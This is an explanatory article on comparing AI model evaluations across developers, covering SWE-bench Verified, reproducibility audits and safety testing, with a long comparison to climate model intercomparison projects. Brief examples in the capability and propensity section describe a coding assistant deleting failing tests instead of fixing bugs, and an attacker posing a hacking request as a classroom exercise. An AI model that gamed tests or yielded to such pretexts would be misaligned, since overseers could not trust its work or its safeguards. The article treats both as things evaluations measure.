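# Tiered diagnostic test suites for comparing AI models across developers

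## What is a tiered diagnostic suite for AI models?

A tiered diagnostic suite is a set of tests, arranged in tiers, for comparing AI models from different developers. Every laboratory computes the scores with the same code, following public rules. Each test is a diagnostic, meaning that it measures one defined property of a model and has its own reported result, even if that result also counts toward an overall score. Climate scientists already compare climate models this way. For general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, the complete suite is only a proposal, though companies and government institutes have built several of its parts.

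### One test, from fault to score

One test for AI models is based on a repair to Django, a free toolkit for building websites in the programming language Python. Django's login function used to query the database even when nobody had supplied a username, until a programmer added a check that makes the function stop early. The model receives a description of the fault and the code from before the repair, and edits the code to fix it. A program then runs tests on the result. Some target the fault, so they fail on the old code and pass once the fault is gone. Others, known as regression tests, pass both before and after a correct repair, so if one fails, the model has broken something else. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model never sees the tests and gets credit only if all of them pass.

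This repair job is a task, a single problem with defined inputs and a defined condition for success. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to test many models. The Django task belongs to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI released it in 2024 after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks. The scorer is the program or person that decides whether an attempt passed. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the term "grader" instead. The score is usually the share of tasks the model solves. An evaluation is a test of a model under stated conditions, together with the resulting score, so the same model can have many evaluations on one benchmark, with different scores.

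Many of those conditions are part of the harness. A language model by itself only produces text, so other software has to pass it the fault report, carry out the commands it writes, return the output and end the run. This software is the harness, and it includes the prompts, tools, memory, retries and control loop. Anthropic points out that anyone who evaluates an "agent" evaluates the harness and the model together. The SWE-bench site has one ranking for arbitrary systems and another, called "Bash Only" after the plain command line Bash, for comparing language models directly.

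The budget limits the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), attempts, time or money that a model may use on a task. The number of attempts and the rule for scoring them can change a score greatly. Suppose a model repairs a fault in 75% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. If it gets three attempts and needs only one success, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. If all three attempts must succeed, the chance is 0.75³, or about 42%. A reader who saw only those two scores would think they came from very different models. Evaluators call the first rule pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one good answer is enough and pass^k for agents that have to work every time.

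Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to draw out a model's best performance, for instance by rewording a confusing prompt or allowing longer reasoning. Weak elicitation can hide abilities that a model does not show under default settings, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, joint guidance from nine countries and the European Union.

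### Capability, propensity and safeguards

The Django task measures a capability, something the model can do. A propensity is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, calls the distinction between capability and propensity the most fundamental in AI evaluation. Safeguards are protections a developer builds in to keep users from getting harmful help from a model, and a safeguard test checks whether they hold when somebody tries to get past them. The industry taxonomy in the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* separates tests for attacks that would defeat every protection at once from tests of a single field, such as information that helps in creating new pathogens.

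An evaluator can run all three kinds of test on the same coding assistant. A capability test measures whether the assistant can find a security hole in a program and write code that exploits it. In a propensity test, the evaluator gives it ordinary bugs to fix and counts how often it deletes the failing test instead of fixing the bug. In a safeguard test, an attacker asks for help breaking into a computer system, claiming it is a classroom exercise, and the evaluator records whether the assistant still refuses.

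The tests may also need different versions of the model. A scorer that only checks answers counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model with its safeguards on can seem less capable of dangerous tasks than it is. *Google, Microsoft, xAI to give US early access to AI models* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reported that developers frequently give the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators can use scores from these versions to judge capability, but can infer little from them about what a member of the public could get from the released product.

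The chemistry benchmark DualChem shows why the results belong on separate lines. The data company Scale AI built it with the same government centre, which has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its 600 questions have both harmless and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 models, and the best were right about 67% of the time. The models also answered most of the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous. Averaging the two findings would be meaningless, because the 67% measures capability, while the readiness to answer comes from the models' propensities, thin safeguards, or both.

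### The four parts of the idea

A tier is a level of the suite, defined by what a model must pass first, by the cost and depth of the test, or by what follows from the result. Dividing the tests into tiers is meant to deal with cost. An automated quiz can run on every new model, but a study with human experts takes far more money and time, so nobody can run every test on every model. The International Network already describes automated tests as useful for screening, alongside periodic human review, which amounts to a rough two-tier scheme.

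The calculation specification is the set of published rules that fix how a score is calculated from a model's outputs and the conditions under which the model produces them. It addresses the problem with the 98% and 42% figures. Specifying the conditions takes most of the work. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the means of access to the model, its settings, its tools, its limits on tokens or queries and, where relevant, the hardware.

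Two teams can follow the same written rules and still handle a timeout or a badly formatted answer differently, and either team can make a programming mistake. If both run the same code, those differences go away, and other people can inspect the code for any remaining mistakes.

Reference ground truth is the independent standard evaluators use to judge whether a result is right. Without it, laboratories can agree on a result and all be wrong. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests with an objective reference from those that rely on a rubric (a written marking scheme), on people's subjective judgement, or on no reference at all. The Django task has an objective reference, which consists of the programmer's own repair and the accompanying tests, but objective references can also be flawed. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of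 its models had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests called a function named `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a model could repair the fault correctly and still fail.

### Reproducing, comparing and inferring

People want three different things from a score, and a suite that delivers one of them may not deliver the others.

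Reproducing a score means testing the same model again under the same conditions and getting the same number, allowing for chance variation. The specification and the code provide most of what this requires, but not everything, because the model's behavior may change between tests. The International Network warns that outputs vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, and that different hosting companies may serve one model with materially different capabilities. A reproduced score can also be wrong, because a faulty test such as `get_annotation` rejects the same good repairs every time.

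When we compare two models' scores, we assume that the difference comes from the models themselves. Burden and colleagues say that benchmarking therefore depends on constant test conditions, since different conditions could also explain the gap. For example, one developer could report 98% with three attempts and another 75% with one. Both results would be reproducible, yet the two models could be equally good. There is disagreement about how much must stay constant. The International Network holds that outputs should always be scored the same way for all models, but that the method of producing them may differ when the goal is to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

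Inferring risk from a score means using a test result to make a claim about harm in the world, which depends on two kinds of validity. Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it claims to measure, and external validity is how well its results carry over to real conditions. Statistics can help with a small part of this inference. Future Ethics, summarising a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that evaluations often conflate accuracy on a benchmark's own questions with accuracy in general. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and gets the same result on every run. Its 80% score has no sampling error for those 500 tasks. If they were a random sample of similar tasks, the score would estimate the model's success rate on such tasks with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), about 1.8 percentage points, and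 a 95% interval from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. But the 500 tasks come from 12 projects in one language, so the uncertainty about software faults in general is greater, and formulas of this kind can't measure it.

OpenAI has used SWE-bench Verified to draw inferences about risk. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete software tasks autonomously as a key component of the "Medium" level in Model Autonomy, one of the company's risk categories. By February 2026, the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI then found contamination, the presence of test tasks or answers in a model's training data or within its reach during the test. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the Django login repair, and models from Anthropic and Google reproduced details of other repairs. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the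 benchmark and stopped reporting them. Another laboratory could still have replicated the 80.9% score, but it would have had little reason to interpret the increase as greater autonomy.

Even a clean and valid capability score is only one input to a judgement about risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes an industry practice in which developers run a variety of evaluations and then analyse the results. For DualChem's chemistry questions, that analysis would have to cover how much further a novice gets with the model than with an internet search, which an accuracy of 67% does not measure.

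### What exists and what is still a proposal

Shared code is the most advanced of the four parts. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, are software packages that query models, handle errors and log results, and both come with many public benchmarks. The evaluator still chooses the prompts, budgets and number of attempts, so two laboratories can use the same package and publish figures that do not match.

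Calculation specifications exist for single benchmarks, but above that level there is mostly advice. NIST said in its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, open for comment until 31 March 2026, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The International Network's guidance followed in July. It covers automated tests, largely of capability, and excludes propensity tests, adversarial tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, which lets readers see that two methods differ but does not standardise the methods themselves. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further in one respect.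 According to the International Network, it requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, though developers can meet this requirement with their own tests.

Reference ground truth is available for tasks such as software repair, though OpenAI found flaws in it, and is much less settled for propensities and safeguards. Tiers are mostly still proposals. *A six-tiered framework for evaluating AI models from repeatability to replaceability* (Tian, Lam and colleagues, 2025) proposes six for biotechnology and medicine. CAISI's work includes automated tests of general skills and national-security assessments in the cyber, chemical and biological domains, but NIST's overview (2026) lists these as kinds of evaluation, not as successive levels.

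A search found no public body that has adopted a tiered diagnostic suite for general-purpose models. This finding is provisional because the search did not cover the EU's AI Office, Chinese agencies or industry consortia such as MLCommons.

The closest match found is the AI Technology Evaluation programme, which NIST (2026) launched in July. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs sequestered tests on them, using tasks the developers cannot see. All models face the same data, metrics and scoring. The programme opened with three tests and results from one model. Its four phases are stages in the programme's growth, and models do not have to pass one to reach the next. DualChem also keeps its questions from developers, but it is a single benchmark. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that the White House completed a voluntary framework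 in August 2026 for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced US models. The government disclosed neither the document nor the metrics when it announced the framework, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, so the framework does not amount to a public calculation specification.

In contrast to a shared suite, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft open for comment until 6 October, sets out a four-stage method for each organisation to build an assessment around its own goals. A notice from the US standards institute ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), contrasts this method with "one-size-fits-all tests". A hospital choosing software may well be better off with such an assessment, but its results would be hard to compare with those of a bank that had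 built a different one.

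## Why can results from different developers not be compared now?

AI developers each test their models by their own method but publish the scores under the same benchmark names, often in a chart beside their rivals' scores. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. OpenAI says scores on it were a standard part of leading model releases from 2024 until the company dropped the benchmark in February 2026.

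### Three developers and one benchmark

*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* (Arnav, 2026) collects the methods behind those scores. Benjamin Arnav noticed how much the methods differed while writing OpenAI's explanation of why it dropped the benchmark. The table shows the main findings, with a dash where the paper gives no detail.

| Model | Developer | Tasks used | Runs averaged | Tools and reasoning |
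|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 489 | – | Command line, file editor, planning tool |
| Claude 4 | Anthropic | 500 | – | No planning tool, reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 500 | 5 | Apparently as for Claude 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 500 | 25 | Reasoning on |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 500 | 5 | Reasoning at maximum effort |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 477 | 4 | – |
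| Gemini 3 | Google | 500, apparently | 10 | Command line, file operations, submit tool |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, confirms on its SWE-bench page that Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for its later models, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. The numbers of runs and the reasoning settings come from Arnav's reading of the developers' documents.

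Some of these differences, such as which tasks a developer leaves out, matter much less than others. Developers usually leave tasks out because the tests don't run reliably on their computers, for example when a test needs network access. Suppose a model solves 80% of OpenAI's 477 tasks. Its score on the full set would be 76.3% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 80.9% if it solved them all. The real effect is probably far smaller. Epoch leaves out 16 tasks and estimates on its SWE-bench page that doing the same on the public leaderboard would move GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

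The number of runs matters even less, as long as the developer reports the average, because more runs make the average steadier but don't tend to raise or lower it. If a single run is typically one point away from the model's long-run score, the average of four runs is typically about half a point away, and the average of 25 is about 0.2 points away.

A model's expected score can change when the developer combines repeated runs in some way other than averaging them. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, OpenAI scored some models by majority vote, where the model answers each problem many times and the most common answer counts. According to Arnav, OpenAI used 64 answers per problem for o1 and 8 for o3, then apparently dropped voting for GPT-5 and gave the model tools. If a model gets a problem right in 40% of its attempts and its wrong answers are spread over many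 different values, its average score on single attempts is 40%, but a vote of 64 almost always picks the right answer. OpenAI warned in a footnote against comparing AIME results with tools to results without them.

Tools and reasoning settings can also change a score substantially. When Epoch upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, the models it retested scored significantly higher. When scores are close, even a different prompt can change which one is higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and 81.42% with a modified prompt. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a timeline of scores reported by Anthropic, uses the higher figure, which is 0.52 points above the previous best of 80.9%. With the lower figure, the timeline would end with a drop of 0.1 points.

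The system card for Opus 4.6 (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks) has a table of SWE-bench Verified results. Arnav considers only the Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scores in it comparable. This seems right for gaps of a point or two, but it is too strict for large gaps. Keenable's timeline starts with Claude 3 Opus at 22%, and settings alone are unlikely to explain a rise of 59 points.

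Readers who look only at the headline chart cannot tell which kind of gap it shows. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* called the model's score state-of-the-art under a bar chart and left the harness details to an appendix. Anthropic's Claude 4 announcement included other companies' models in its chart and again left the method to an appendix.

### The Evaluation Cards audit

Three companies and one benchmark may not be representative. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger part of the public record. As of 4 June 2026, its collection held 101,955 results (the abstract gives 101,843) for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations.

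Most of this data came from Every Eval Ever, a shared repository of test results. Its results come from programs that convert the logs of common testing software, from leaderboards, and from direct contributions. The researchers added machine-written descriptions of the benchmarks and details of the models from public catalogues. They then had to match records that used different names for the same thing, since a model may be listed as "gpt-4" in one source and "OpenAI GPT-4" in another. They checked 200 model names and 200 benchmark names by hand and found that their software had matched 98.3% of the models correctly, but only 77.4% of the benchmarks.

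**Missing settings.** Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric for a record of the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words, and the maximum output length. For tests of agents, they also checked for a record of the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. A combination has a reproducibility gap if any required item is missing, and they found such a gap in 48,698 cases, or 96.5%. The maximum output length was missing in 95.6% and the temperature in 93.9%, and no agent test had a recorded plan or limits.

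This is a minimal requirement. A record could meet it without stating how many runs the developer averaged or which tasks it left out, and so omit many of the differences between the rows in the SWE-bench table. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the audit, asks developers for more details on its *Evaluation Cards* site, including the reasoning budget, harness version, test set and number of attempts.

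The bar may be too high in another respect, because the audit checks the record in the collection, and a setting can be lost before it gets there. If somebody copies a score from a chart but leaves out a setting given in the appendix, the setting counts as missing even though the developer published it. Such losses could affect the audit's comparison of developers with outsiders. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both, the developers' records contained 0.0% of the basic settings on average, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders'. Reuel and colleagues take this to mean that developers document their tests less well. They may be right, but outsiders' results may also be more likely to arrive as software logs, which can include the settings.

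**Thin documentation.** The audit also scores each benchmark on 28 items, such as its goals, scoring rules and known limitations. The median benchmark has about three of them (10.7%). Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one of the machine-written descriptions, so the median benchmark almost certainly lacks one, and its score doesn't show how badly benchmark authors document their work. Among the benchmarks used on GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the others 11%.

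**Disagreement between parties.** Of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from one party only, so nobody could check one score against another. For the rest, the audit takes the highest and lowest reported scores and flags a divergence if

(highest − lowest) / (length of the metric's scale) > 0.05.

On a scale from 0 to 100, that means a gap of more than five points. Reuel and colleagues report that 7.2% of pairs with more than one party diverged, and that 94 of 181 groups of scores from several organisations on the same metric did, or 51.9%. These results look contradictory because the percentages have different denominators. About 900 pairs have more than one party, but at most 181 of them can have supplied a group of scores to compare. The 7.2% therefore seems to count the remaining pairs as agreeing, although the audit had no scores to compare for them.

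Different organisations can report very different scores for the same model on the same test. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. The model gets about one problem in seven wrong at the lowest score and about one in ninety at the highest. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, one organisation gave Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9% and another gave it 61.8%. However, Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

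### What the selection does to the numbers

The collection holds only what people contributed or what software could convert and copy. It overrepresents English-language benchmarks and the largest models, which affects each headline number differently.

Every pair counts equally towards the 98.2%. One leaderboard can test many models that nobody else tests, and each of them adds single-source pairs. Well-known models are tested by far more organisations. GPT-5 had results from 19, and on MMLU-Pro 166 of the 401 models had results from at least two. The percentage is a poor guide to the models that most readers want to compare. Mistakes in matching benchmark names can also raise the percentage. If the software files one benchmark under two names, results from two organisations for the same model on that benchmark can be counted as two single-source pairs.

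The opposite mistake, merging two different benchmarks, would inflate the 51.9% because the audit would then compare scores that need not agree. With 181 groups, a few dozen such errors would change the result a great deal. The groups also include only models and benchmarks that several organisations chose to test, so they are weak evidence about the rest. On MMLU-Pro, the audit flagged disagreements between sources for only six of the 166 models.

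The audit's five-point threshold is also a problem because it doesn't account for chance. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so two runs of the same model that differ by two problems are 6.7 points apart and count as divergent. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, two results must differ by at least 26 tasks to count as divergent. But the best score on that benchmark rose by only six points in the six months before OpenAI stopped using it, so differences too small for the audit to flag could still determine which developer appears to be ahead.

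The audit is good evidence that most scores are published without the information needed to check them, but much weaker evidence that half of all scores would change if someone else ran the test.

### Safety results

In the audit, developers are the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks. The safety figure depends partly on how the benchmarks were categorized. Reuel and colleagues had a language model sort them by name, and people then corrected the list, adding the safety label to four sets of hacking tasks, including CyBench and CyberGym. The figure also leaves out any test that a developer runs in-house and never submits to a public collection, and Arnav notes that companies report internal evaluations that nobody else can run.

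Developers who report SWE-bench Verified scores at least start from the same tasks, but in safety testing each developer decides which risks to track, which tests to use and which results would be worrying. Anthropic reports tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy, while OpenAI tracks capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. Both policies link dangerous capabilities to protective measures, but a "level" in one has no fixed equivalent in the other. The audit does not cover whether a score is good enough for a safety threshold, because that depends on the use and the jurisdiction.

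Chemical weapons make a useful example, since the results can take so many forms. Imagine three developers who have, without knowing it, built equally capable models:

| | Test | Version tested | Result | Developer's own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Chemistry questions | Safeguards removed | 67% correct | 75% |
| Developer B | Novices plan a synthesis with the model or with internet search only | Safeguards removed | 30% of steps correct with the model, 20% without | Twice the search-only result |
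| Developer C | Requests for harmful instructions | Released product | 98% refused | 95% |

All three could truthfully announce that their model had met the company's safety standard. A reader could not rank the models or tell whether they were equally capable. Even if A and C switched to B's test, their results might not match. B's novices got 30% of the steps right with the model, 1.5 times their score without it. If another developer recruited people who were worse at searching and got only 10% right on their own, a score of 30% with the model would be a threefold improvement, and the model would fail B's threshold.

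Some published figures compare a model only with the same developer's earlier one. Anthropic announced that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than the model before it. That could mean wrongly refusing 11% of harmless requests instead of 20%, or 2.2% instead of 4%. The figure shows progress, but readers can't compare it with another developer's without knowing the starting rate and the set of requests used.

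A developer that gives its model too few attempts or a poorly built harness on SWE-bench Verified lowers its own score, so it has a reason to fix the problem. On a test of dangerous knowledge, the same flaws make the model look safer. Readers therefore need to know more about the test conditions behind a low score on the dangerous-knowledge test than behind a high coding score, and those conditions are harder to check when the tests are in-house.

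### Why developers change their methods

Some changes come from haste. Arnav describes the weeks before a launch as intense and sometimes chaotic. In his example, a team plans ten runs and loses three to infrastructure failures, but everybody else is ready to release the model, so the team reports an average of five. This does little harm if the runs failed at random. If they failed because long, difficult tasks overloaded the system, the average may make the model look better than it is.

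Other changes are improvements. Anthropic went from 489 tasks to 500 after fixing the ones that had not worked. Turning reasoning on for Opus 4.6 can be defended as better elicitation, since a score without it may be a poor measure of what the model can do for customers who use reasoning. Arnav also grants that there is a case for letting developers use their own tools, because they train their models to work with them. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified over faulty tests and contamination and moved to SWE-bench Pro, which it considered less contaminated. Anthropic still reported Verified scores for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, so even this well-founded change left fewer results to compare between the two companies.

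Improving a benchmark's method makes new scores more informative, but it also makes old scores harder to use unless someone retests the older models. After its upgrade in February 2026, Epoch retested the most important models, gave its version of the benchmark a new number, and removed results from earlier versions from the default chart on its SWE-bench page.

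## How do climate scientists compare models from different developers?

Climate scientists have had much the same problem as AI developers. Each modelling centre evaluated its own model by its own method. As Hoffman, Hassler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rapid Evaluation Framework for the CMIP7 Assessment Fast Track*, the findings were scattered over many papers, hard to compare, and often too late to use in international climate reports. The remedy is for every centre to simulate the same situations, save the output in the same format and run the same public software on it.

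A climate model calculates how temperature, wind, rainfall and other quantities change over years or centuries, given conditions such as sunlight and greenhouse gases. Conventional models solve equations from physics, AI models learn how the atmosphere behaves from past data, and hybrid models combine both methods.

### Common experiments, formats and software

The first coordinated comparison, the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), dates from 1989. Every centre gave its model of the atmosphere the same observed sea surface temperatures, so differences in the simulated weather had to come from the models. According to *The CUISINES Framework for Conducting Exoplanet Model Intercomparison Projects, Version 1.0* (2024), the World Climate Research Programme formally established a larger project, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in 1995. The paper extends the practice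 to models of planets around other stars.

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) lists the five standard simulations a model must complete to enter CMIP. One is the AMIP experiment. The other four include a simulated ocean and cover the climate before industrialisation, the historical period, a rise in carbon dioxide of 1% a year for 140 years (to about four times the starting level), and a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. The sudden quadrupling shows how each model responds to the same large change, though nobody expects it to happen in reality.

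The common format fixes the names, units and file structure of the output. For example, air temperature two metres above the ground is always named `tas`, and precipitation is always named `pr`. One program can then read the output of every model, and the people who run that program don't need access to the models.

One such program is ESMValTool, an open-source package that compares model output with observations. It is also one of four packages in CMIP's newest tool, the Rapid Evaluation Framework, which is a collection of diagnostics. As Hoffman and colleagues use the term, a diagnostic normally compares one model variable with a reference dataset and can contain several metrics, such as the average error and the correlation. The framework runs automatically when a centre publishes its output in the shared archive, but it skips output that breaks the naming rules. Centres can also run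 it privately while developing a model.

CMIP launched a first version of its model evaluation in October 2025 and one for the current generation of models, CMIP7, in March 2026. It attaches a warning to the CMIP7 results until more than 20 centres and 20 models have contributed, and tells readers not to use the results to identify "good" or "bad" models. It is cautious because the ranking of climate models changes considerably with the variable chosen, as two research groups showed in 2008, according to *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026). A model can be among the best for temperature and among the worst for rainfall, so an overall ranking depends on the weight given to each.

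AI climate models need some adaptation to fit into this system. In *A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models*, Pallotta, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran another of the four packages, the PCMDI Metrics Package, on the Allen Institute for AI's ACE2 and three versions of Google's NeuralGCM, after converting the models' output to the CMIP format. None of the four models produced sea-level pressure, a standard variable, so the researchers trained a separate neural network to estimate it from related quantities. Scores based on that estimate include errors from both the climate model and the network.

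Some models also broke down during long simulations. Only three runs of one NeuralGCM version stayed stable until the end of 2014, and no run of another version did, so some of NeuralGCM's rainfall results come from shorter or fewer simulations. Dropping the failed runs without reporting them would make an unstable model look better than it is. Pallotta and colleagues avoid this by treating stability as a result in its own right.

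### Eight AI models in one experiment

AIMIP, the AI counterpart of AMIP, was designed to avoid these obstacles. In its first phase, Henn and colleagues compared eight AI models from six groups, including Google Research, NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI. Developers could train their models only on 1979–2014 data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Each model then simulated late 1978 to 2024 with the same sea surface temperatures and sea ice, so 2015–2024 served as a test period outside the training data. Because the weather in any single run is partly chance, each group submitted five runs per model, most of them started from slightly different weather or with different random numbers.

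The evaluation had five criteria:

- the average error, or bias, in each variable
- the long-term trend
- the response to El Niño, a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific
- the size of day-to-day variations
- the response to a sea surface 2 K or 4 K warmer everywhere (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius)

Most of the AI models had smaller biases relative to ERA5 than GFDL-CM4, the one conventional model in the comparison, did. The comparison favored the AI models, because they were trained on ERA5 and GFDL-CM4 was not. It also covered only years in their training data, because the GFDL-CM4 data end in 2014. The AI models also reproduced most of the El Niño pattern. Their day-to-day variations were typically 2–10% too small, except in rainfall, where nearly every model's variations were too large over most wet regions.

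The models differed much more on warming. The table leaves out the coarser version of NeuralGCM, which shares its internal state with the version shown.

| Model | Developer | Warming in 2015–2024 | Air over land when the sea is warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Allen Institute for AI | Less accurate | Cools |
| cBottle-1.3 | NVIDIA | Less accurate | Cools |
| MD-1.5 v0.9 | University of Maryland | Less accurate | Cools |
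| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Arches Weather | More accurate | Warms, but without the extra warming expected over land |
| DLESyM | University of Washington and NVIDIA | More accurate | Warms more than the sea |
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Google Research | More accurate | Warms more than the sea |

Most of the models underestimated the warming trends, even in the training period. The three least accurate on recent warming were also the three that simulated cooler land when the sea got warmer. Perhaps they learned too weak a link between sea and air temperatures, though with so few models the match may be a coincidence.

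The warm-sea tests have no definitive right answer, because nobody has observed today's atmosphere above an ocean that is uniformly 4 K warmer. Physical theory and conventional models suggest that the air over the sea should warm about as much as the water, and the air over land by more. Scientists can therefore call a cooling of the land implausible, but they can't use these expectations to tell which of two models is better if both warm the land by plausible but different amounts.

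One possible cause of the cooling is how some developers filled the gaps over land in maps of sea surface temperature. They used a constant that stayed the same when the sea got warmer. But ACE2.1-ERA5 needed no such filling and still produced cooling over land, while the ArchesWeather models used the constant without producing that cooling. Henn and colleagues conclude that model design must matter too.

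The common rules affected the results as well. Developers could not use carbon dioxide as an input, because its level rises steadily and a model could use it to identify the date, learning to associate a certain level with a certain El Niño. An earlier version of ACE2 that did use carbon dioxide followed the observed warming, and Henn and colleagues think the ban probably explains why the new version doesn't. The ban also limits how people can use these models. In *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) consider it a minimum requirement for AI in climate modelling that users can change influences such as greenhouse gases independently of one another. An AIMIP model can pick up the effects of carbon dioxide only through their correlation with sea temperature.

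One entry, DLESyM, broke the rules because its developers had trained it on data up to June 2016, which included a year and a half of the ten-year test period. Henn and colleagues kept it in the comparison and disclosed the overlap. Brian Henn both trained the Allen Institute's entry and evaluated all the models. This would be a serious conflict of interest if readers had to take the scores on trust, but the outputs and evaluation code are public, so anyone can redo the calculations.

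### Why ERA5 serves as the truth

ERA5 is a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which means that it combines past observations with a weather model to fill in the places and times that nobody measured. It covers the whole globe hour by hour on a regular grid, which no set of instruments does. AIMIP also uses it for consistency, because every model was trained on it and so had the same target.

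ERA5 is an imperfect reference because observations only poorly constrain its rainfall and some of its climate trends. For instance, ERA5 shows rainfall growing more intense along a band of the central Pacific, which neither the AI models nor GFDL-CM4 fully reproduced. Henn and colleagues point out that this may not be an error in GFDL-CM4, because ERA5's rainfall trends don't fully match those in datasets built from observations, such as that of the Global Precipitation Climatology Project. Pallotta and colleagues used that project's data for rainfall and ERA5 for everything else.

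When the reference is wrong, a model scores best by repeating the error. The choice of reference can also affect how developers train their models. Google had trained earlier rainfall versions of NeuralGCM on satellite measurements as well as ERA5, but for AIMIP it trained the model's rainfall on ERA5 to be consistent with the protocol. Beucler and colleagues describe a similar problem in weather forecasting, where AI models struggle to predict the intensity of tropical cyclones. This is consistent with known errors in the ERA5 data the models typically train on. The researchers found the weakness by checking the forecasts against a separate archive of storm records.

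### ClimateBench v2: three tiers for a question about 2050

ClimateBench v2, which Watson-Parris and colleagues published in 2026, is the closest existing match to a tiered diagnostic suite. It accepts conventional, AI and hybrid models. Its purpose is to assess how well they predict changes in regional temperature and rainfall by 2050, relative to 1995–2014, for a given emissions path. Nobody can check these predictions until 2050, so the tests measure things that should be related to their accuracy.

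**Tier I** tests physical admissibility. A model must pass every required test that applies to it before it gets any score. In a simulation of the pre-industrial climate, the energy entering and leaving at the top of the atmosphere must balance to within 0.5 watts per square metre. A model with a larger imbalance could warm or cool with no outside cause. Rain and evaporation must also balance, to within 0.05 millimetres a day. When carbon dioxide quadruples, the land must warm more than the sea, and the Arctic must warm at least 1.5 times as much as the global average. Such checks matter most for AI models, which don't conserve energy or mass unless they are designed to. *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models* (2024) had already listed similar checks, including one that no substance in the air has a negative mass.

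A model without an ocean can skip the ocean tests, but a developer cannot skip tests of a quantity the model does produce. The requirement to pass Tier I first is hard to apply to older models, because only seven of 60 models from the previous generation, CMIP6, come with all the simulations that the required tests need. The example scorecard for the next tier covers 24 CMIP6 models, so most of them cannot have passed all of Tier I.

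**Tier II: withheld observations.** All observations from 2015 onward are reserved for testing. AI developers must end their training data in 2014 and declare what they used. Each model needs at least three runs, and preferably ten, because the score depends on the whole range of outcomes a model produces. The measure is the fair continuous ranked probability score, or fair CRPS. For M runs with results x₁ to x_M and an observation y, it is

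fair CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xₘ − y| − [1 / (2M(M − 1))] Σ |xₘ − xₙ|

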